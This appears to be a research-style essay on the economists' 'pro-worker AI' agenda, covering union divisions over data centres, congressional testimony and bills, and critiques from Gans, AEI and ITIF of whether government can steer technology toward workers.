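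For construction unions, the AI industry is a source of work. NABTU announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and, in April, a labour agreement for building a data-centre campus in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*). The electricians' and plumbers' unions, among others, have also joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data-centre construction (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*).

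Their main argument is that data centres create jobs. Spending on data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026, while other private non-residential construction had fallen by nearly 8 percent in the year to June. Construction workers often earn good hourly pay but struggle to find steady work. In Northern Virginia, one IBEW branch has taken on hundreds of apprentices because of data centres. Its political coordinator, Don Slaiman, argued in The New York Times that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and using chatbots should support the data centres that make this possible.

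These gains are real, but they do not depend on whether AI is pro-worker in the economists' sense. An electrician earns the same for wiring a data centre whether its software helps office workers or replaces them.

Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied to Slaiman in The Guardian that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology these centres make possible. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants have backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause construction until federal safeguards exist. Arria also describes rank-and-file members resisting union leaders who embrace AI. Opponents of data centres worry about water, electricity bills and pollution as well as jobs.

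The division is not simply between manual and office workers. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, appeared with Sanders when he presented the bill but does not support a national moratorium. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want to require a human safety operator in robotaxis and self-driving trucks. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Bomey that the whole point of a robotaxi is to get rid of the driver. The companies answer that safer vehicles would save lives.

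The AFL-CIO's members are divided over AI. In March 2026 it sponsored a Washington meeting on how to fight back against AI that displaces workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026). It has still kept its partnership with Microsoft. Mills Rodrigo attributes its leaders' reluctance to oppose data centres to these internal divisions. Shuler argues for cooperation on the grounds that the people who do a job know best how it works, so companies should "get workers in the lab". Arthur Wheaton, a labour scholar at Cornell, told Bomey that many unions will support technology if it comes with training and does not replace jobs. Construction unions can get both from the data-centre boom, but Turner's office workers have no assurance that they will.

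## Have policymakers adopted the agenda, and did the Nobel Prize matter?

Much of the economists' agenda, including changes to taxes, research funding and antitrust enforcement, depends on the government. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Acemoglu warned the House Budget Committee about excessive automation and criticised the tax code for encouraging it, according to VentureBeat's *Congress probes how AI will impact U.S. economic recovery*. Congress has heard from him again since, and other witnesses cite his research. But the bills on AI and jobs deal mostly with data and training.

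### Evidence to Congress

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of forums on AI. For the 2 November session on the workforce, Acemoglu (2023) offered a diagnosis and proposals in *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum*. He estimated that automation accounts for about 50 to 70 percent of the increase in wage inequality between demographic groups in the United States, but this estimate mostly concerns robots, other machinery and older software. His evidence on AI itself was more limited. In the late 2010s, workplaces with tasks that AI could automate were among the first to adopt it, and they reduced hiring at the same time.

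Three of his four proposals developed ideas from the September memo. He suggested that "National Institutes of Computing", modelled on the National Institutes of Health, could coordinate research on AI that complements workers, and that the federal workplace safety agency could regulate surveillance. On taxes, he estimated that firms and workers together pay 25 to 30 percent on labour, while the rate on investment in equipment and computers is only about 5 percent. His fourth proposal was clearer property rights over data, to support a market in high-quality data.

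None of these would strengthen unions. Acemoglu also warned that higher minimum wages, which unions generally support, could encourage firms to automate more.

Six days later he testified to the Senate homeland security committee. In his written testimony, Acemoglu (2023) called for "pro-human" AI, meaning both pro-worker and pro-citizen, and attributed perhaps as much as three quarters of the surge in wage inequality to automation, a higher upper estimate. According to MeriTalk's *Hill Witnesses Call for Creation of Federal AI Agency*, he told senators the government might need a new agency to lead on technology, as DARPA has done. He also suggested taxing digital advertising.

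The senators raised issues well beyond jobs. *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Adkins, 2023) reports that the chairman, Gary Peters, asked whether unfettered innovation would solve society's problems, and that Acemoglu "completely" disagreed that it would. Jon Ossoff asked Acemoglu about legal duties for companies that hold people's data. Ron Johnson doubted that Congress, "this dysfunctional place", would find the right answers.

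Later witnesses have used the economists' research to support different conclusions. In October 2025 Schor (2025), a sociologist at Boston College, cited Acemoglu's work on automation to help explain the problem, but she proposed a 32-hour week, which the economists do not. The economist Liya Palagashvili cited both Acemoglu and Autor in Senate testimony in 2026. She reported that about 95 percent of firms using AI had seen no change in total employment, and that firms used it far more often to augment workers than to replace their tasks.

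The clearest citation of the agenda itself came on 3 March 2026, when Mark Muro, a senior fellow at Brookings, addressed a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Muro (2026) cited *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* less than a week after its release, as MIT Stone Center's *Testimony from Mark Muro* (2026) noted. He stressed AI's ability to expand human expertise and urged Congress to build a national platform for AI adoption, according to Brookings' *How the U.S. can maintain its edge in AI* (2026). Brookings published the paper, so Muro would probably have known of it whether or not its authors had won a prize.

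### What the prize changed

Acemoglu and Johnson won their prize "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity", according to the citation quoted in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*. Their prize-winning research is about why some countries are rich and others poor. Like *Power and Progress*, it gives political power a large part in deciding who prospers. But the prize did not endorse any policy on AI, and Autor was not among the winners.

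Congress was interested in the subject before the Nobel announcement in October 2024. Acemoglu had given evidence at least three times by then, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on preparing workers for AI on 25 September 2024 (Senate HELP Committee, *Reading the Room*). Hearings continued afterwards. At one in July 2026 on AI's impact on the workforce, Justin Heck (2026) told senators that public debate had focused "almost entirely" on whether AI would augment jobs or automate them. That distinction is close to the economists' own, but many other people use it too.

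The prize is more visible in press coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* mentions it when introducing the authors, and even hostile reviewers of the paper bring it up. It may also have made Acemoglu a more attractive target. In August 2026 The Economist attacked his new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, and called him "oddly unconvincing"; he replied in public. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends him as a laureate who angered The Economist by taking workers' side, though it finds his proposals "all too vague". But Acemoglu and Johnson could reach a large audience before the prize, since The New York Times and the Los Angeles Times had both published their articles on AI in 2023.

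AI executives also warned of large job losses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested in February 2026 that it could replace all white-collar work within 18 months. Shapero cites these warnings in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* as background to a press conference where Senator Bernie Sanders and union leaders warned about AI. The Nobel Prize probably gave journalists a quick reason to take the economists seriously, but there is no good evidence that it helped advance a bill.

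### Nine directions and a few bills

*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, counts six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly address AI's effects on the labour market. The bills focus mainly on collecting data and supporting training, neither of which would do much to change what AI companies build.

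Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced one of the six in November 2025. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs and other job effects of AI to the Department of Labor every quarter, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). The department would publish the results. Hawley justified the bill by citing unnamed "experts" who forecast that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. The reports could eventually help test the economists' claim that firms favour automation, but employers would have to judge which layoffs AI had caused.

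In March 2026 Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds introduced the Economy of the Future Commission Act. The commission, made up of legislators and outside experts, would publish expected employment changes within seven months of enactment and recommend legislation within 13 months. Its remit includes training, unemployment insurance and taxation, so it could consider the economists' tax proposal but would not have to. *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (Warner's office, 2026) lists Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM among the supporters. Microsoft "strongly supports" the bill. The list includes no union, even though Microsoft had promised to work with the AFL-CIO on policy. The only prominent economist listed is Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford.

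Warner's Investing in American Workers Act, from December 2025, comes closer to one of the nine directions. It would give employers a tax incentive to pay for training that leads to recognised credentials, but it would not address the wider tax advantage of machines over labour.

| Policy direction in the 2026 paper | Nearest federal measure | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| A more even tax code | Investing in American Workers Act | Encourages some training |
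| AI expertise in government | Economy of the Future Commission Act | Creates a temporary commission, where the economists want a permanent advisory division |
| Worker voice | PRO Act, a bill to make it easier to form unions | Strengthens bargaining in general |
| Health care and education, research grants, prizes, antitrust, expertise theft, licensing | No close match among the bills above | Bills on antitrust, copyright or licensing may exist for other reasons |

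None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The federal government paid for at least one tool that the economists regard as promising, but before they began their campaign. In 2021 the US patent office began adding AI to its search software, including a feature called More Like This, which finds documents similar to one that an examiner has marked as relevant. By June 2024 almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one of the AI features. Acemoglu and colleagues' "tentative" view is that the tool is pro-worker. It could make examiners' expertise more valuable by letting them compare inventions more deeply, but it may just save labour if it only speeds up the same searches.

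The Trump administration has adopted similar language but means something different by it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance promised a "pro-worker growth path for AI" and warned against excessive regulation. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration called its approach "worker-first" and proposed training and labour-market research. On this view, AI helps workers mainly by raising productivity and creating jobs, so the government has little need to favour one kind of AI over another. President Trump has also floated the idea of AI companies giving the government equity, with the returns going to the public, which would redistribute some of the industry's profits without changing what it builds.

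### The unions' own programme

AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler is sceptical of the equity idea. In June 2026 she told Semafor's Eleanor Mueller that not much was happening at the federal level and that state legislatures were "where the game is". The federation had set up a task force on state AI laws in summer 2025 and followed it with the Workers First Initiative on AI, a set of principles backed by an education and mobilisation campaign. Its local bodies have pressed for legislation in states including Massachusetts, Illinois and New York, and the federation has filed its principles with the Minnesota House of Representatives.

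The states have been more active than Congress. In its announcement of the initiative, the AFL-CIO said that all 50 had considered AI regulation and about 40 had passed some. That count covers AI laws of every kind, so it does not show how many protect workers or how many favour technology that creates new tasks.

The AFL-CIO's *Introduction* to its principles states that "Harmful AI is not inevitable". Acemoglu had written much the same to Schumer's forum, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The federation created its Technology Institute in 2021, two years before *Power and Progress* was published. The order of priorities also differs. The AFL-CIO's first principle is stronger labour rights and wider collective bargaining, which the economists leave out of their nine directions. Both programmes include worker input into research, which People's World's *AFL-CIO's Shuler*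 describes as part of the federation's agenda.

The difference is clearer in a series of policy briefs that the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with close ties to unions, is publishing with the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute and two other groups. They call the series "a pro-worker AI policy playbook", but here "pro-worker" describes the policy rather than the technology. In the first brief, *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (October 2026), Mary Beech proposes larger and longer-lasting unemployment benefits, wider eligibility, better incentives for employers, and improvements to delivery and data. She is cautious about a separate scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI, partly because it would be hard to decide who qualifies. Microsoft, for instance, denied that AI was replacing the jobs it cut in July, so its former employees might struggle to prove a claim.

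Unemployment insurance helps people after they lose a job, whatever the cause. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts responses to AI into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Unemployment insurance is a buffer in those terms, while most of the economists' proposals are attempts to steer. Acemoglu told Schumer's forum that he doubted a strategy based mainly on redistribution could bring shared prosperity. But benefits could help workers soon after Congress raised them, while research grants might take years to produce a useful tool.

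The second brief, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, came out on 30 November. In it, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers need "countervailing power" and ask Congress to pass the PRO Act. Acemoglu and Johnson use the same term in their book, but the economist John Kenneth Galbraith made it famous in the 1950s, so neither pair necessarily took it from the other.

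Poydock and Sanders want to give workers the power to decide which uses of AI to accept. A stronger union might use that power to demand new kinds of work and training, as the economists hope, or it might prefer to keep the technology out. The Economic Policy Institute has also warned against putting AI ahead of older problems. Its policy director, Celine McNicholas, said in a statement that exploitative employers would benefit if advocates lost focus on wider labour reform.

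### Is the definition coherent?

Joshua Gans, who objects to the economists' loose use of "pro-worker AI", also sees a tension in their definition, which requires a technology both to expand what workers can do and to make their expertise more valuable. Giving more people a skill makes that skill less scarce. Gans compares this with education. When few people could read, those who could read did very well, and universal schooling ended their advantage. The paper's logic implies that schooling had a mixed effect on workers, yet Gans doubts that anyone, including the three economists, would deny it was pro-worker.

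Both halves of the definition can hold if demand for a skill grows faster than the number of people who have it. Suppose fibre optics create work for 1,000 installers when only 200 electricians have the skill. Another 300 could learn it and it would still be scarce. Once 1,000 have learned it, the extra pay may shrink. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that trainees eventually become incumbents, who may dislike a tool that trains their competitors faster. A technology could therefore be pro-worker for its first generation of users but have an ambiguous effect on the next.

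They also have an answer to Gans's criticism about education, although their paper came out before it. They call expertise-leveling technology ambiguous because some workers lose from it, and say in a note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" do not always mean the same thing. Universal schooling could be excellent for society and still reduce the pay of people who could already read. Their position is consistent, but it makes "pro-worker" a weaker guide to policy, because a government might reasonably prefer a tool that does not qualify as pro-worker.

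Gans is more convincing when he says that the examples do not fit the categories well. One example is a Chinese delivery platform that added a voice chatbot to its app in 2024 so that couriers with hearing impairments could communicate with customers by phone. These couriers had received lower customer ratings than others with similar experience, and the chatbot closed the gap. The economists call this a straightforward case of pro-worker AI. The chatbot is plainly a good tool, but it creates no new task, and it helps one group of workers compete with another. Under the paper's own classification, it looks like expertise-leveling technology.

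Gans also asks what the market is failing to price. With fossil fuels it was pollution, but he sees no comparable cause behind what he calls a "laundry list" of policies. The economists partly answer this objection by offering causes, including managers' wish to weaken workers' bargaining position. They cite Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's finding that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. The link from cause to remedy is clear for taxes, where the tax code favours machines, fairly clear for antitrust, and much less clear for licensing. The size of the problem is also uncertain, and the economists' own wording varies. In the Hamilton Project version, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, while in the abstract of the working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues write only that they "may lead to underinvestment".

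### Can government steer technology?

In *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI) builds on Gans's criticism. It argues that officials know too little to pick the right technologies and might lock in today's ideas about work. Cash machines seemed likely to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets led to new careers in financial analysis. AEI supports training, safety nets and competitive markets, so its programme partly overlaps with those of the economists and the unions. It expects that AI will raise productivity and that wages will "eventually follow".

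The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that endorsed the Warner-Rounds commission, goes further in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), which argues that living standards rise largely because machines take over old tasks, many of them unpleasant. It cites federal figures showing that about 66 percent of workers who lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again when surveyed. The three economists do not oppose all job loss, however, and write that automation is not "intrinsically undesirable". Acemoglu's Senate testimony also gives a reason to doubt that wages always recover, since employment and wages fell more in the parts of the United States that adopted industrial robots faster.

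The economists' main reply is that the government already steers technology. In 2009 Congress created incentives and penalties to make hospitals adopt electronic health records, and the share using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all within a decade. Public insurance pays for 43 percent of American health care, and governments fund 92 percent of spending on schools, so public buyers can strongly influence which tools are used in both. The economists would use competitions rather than detailed specifications to avoid picking winners too early, though they doubt American politics would tolerate many publicly funded failures. At the launch of the paper, Acemoglu said government could not do the job alone, and Autor spoke of steering technology only "modestly", according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026).

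The example of health records shows that the government can spread a technology quickly, but not that officials can tell in advance which technology will make workers' expertise more valuable. AEI's objection is therefore strongest against grants, prizes and public purchasing, where officials have to choose a technology, and much weaker against equal taxes on labour and equipment, which would leave that choice to firms. The patent office is a discouraging precedent for the first three measures, because about five years after it began adding AI to its search software, the economists still could not say for certain whether the tool was pro-worker.
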